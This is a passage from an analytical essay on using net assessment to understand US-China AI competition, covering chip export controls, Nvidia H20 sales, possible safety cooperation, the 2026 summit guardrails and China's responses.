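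Finally, the Pentagon's competitive strategists in the 1980s tried to plan fifteen to twenty years ahead, but some moves in AI last only months. The H20 went from restricted to permitted to unwelcome in China between April and September 2025. Rules about particular chips have rarely lasted much more than a year before someone changed them or got round them. Controls on chipmaking machines last longer. Washington has blocked China from buying ASML's best machines since 2019, and Epoch AI expects the effect on Chinese chips to last until at least 2030.

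### Using the method to make the rivalry safer

Planners could also use net assessment to look for moves that reduce the danger to both sides. They might find limits that both governments could accept, or ways to lead the rival to spend more on safety, much as the Pentagon hoped to steer Moscow towards air defence.

For AI, one such move would be to publish good safety tests and methods, so that Chinese developers could adopt them cheaply. Another would be to require testing for any model that companies sell in American or European markets. Such moves work only if the rival is inclined to respond but has not yet committed the money, which may be true of China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi was more willing than Trump to discuss common rules, though calling for cooperation commits him to little.

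One difficulty is that safety work is not clearly separate from other work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. Spending on safety would therefore not necessarily slow China's progress, though this matters only to a planner who wants China both to invest in safety and to slow down.

Trickery is a more serious problem. A planner might hope to divert a rival into safety research that the planner considers useless. This could work only in secret, and if Beijing found out, it would have reason to distrust every later honest proposal. The United States therefore has to choose between using safety research to deceive China and using safety as a basis for agreement.

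American officials have already tried to steer Chinese developers, though towards dependence rather than safety. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the purpose of allowing H20 sales was to get them "addicted to the American AI stack." Rhodium Group doubted that this could work, because Beijing's basic principle is not to let its security depend on its main rival. Announcing the aim in public probably made it harder to achieve.

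The United States and China have made a little more progress on agreed limits. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, their leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the leaders also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

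These are modest steps, and the promise about military decisions would be very hard to check. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check if each side knew how many chips the other had. Export controls may make that harder to know, because the United States can learn a lot about Chinese computing capacity from Nvidia's sales records, but much less when Chinese companies use Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

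### A calm diagnosis and a hostile move

Net assessment may not lower alarm, because a reassuring finding can also support an aggressive policy. A worst-case planner might want chip controls because China seems about to overtake the United States. If a net assessor instead found that China was far behind in computing capacity and likely to stay there, an official could recommend the same controls to exploit that weakness, and the two policies would look identical to Chinese leaders.

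The American government states its aim openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that the November restrictions will "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. It gives as its reason the danger that such models could help develop weapons or support cyberattacks. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

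Soviet planners misread an innocent decision when they took closely spaced missile silos as a sign of a surprise attack. Better communication can clear up that kind of misunderstanding, but the United States and China have conflicting aims in AI. Chinese officials who think the United States wants to hold back their AI industry are right, even if they exaggerate the hostility behind the policy.

So far Beijing's actions have been milder than its language. On 17 November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).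 That may show restraint, or a wish to keep the threat in reserve during trade talks. The extension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the previous one.

Officials can make a control less hostile by limiting it to the uses they say they fear. The November restrictions exempt the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which fits a concern about military and intelligence uses. Officials could also state what China would have to do to get a control lifted. But such assurances mean little if Washington trades its security controls for other concessions. In June 2025 Bessent told the Senate that the United States would not exchange chips for rare earths. The next month Lutnick suggested that the H20 decision had been such an exchange.
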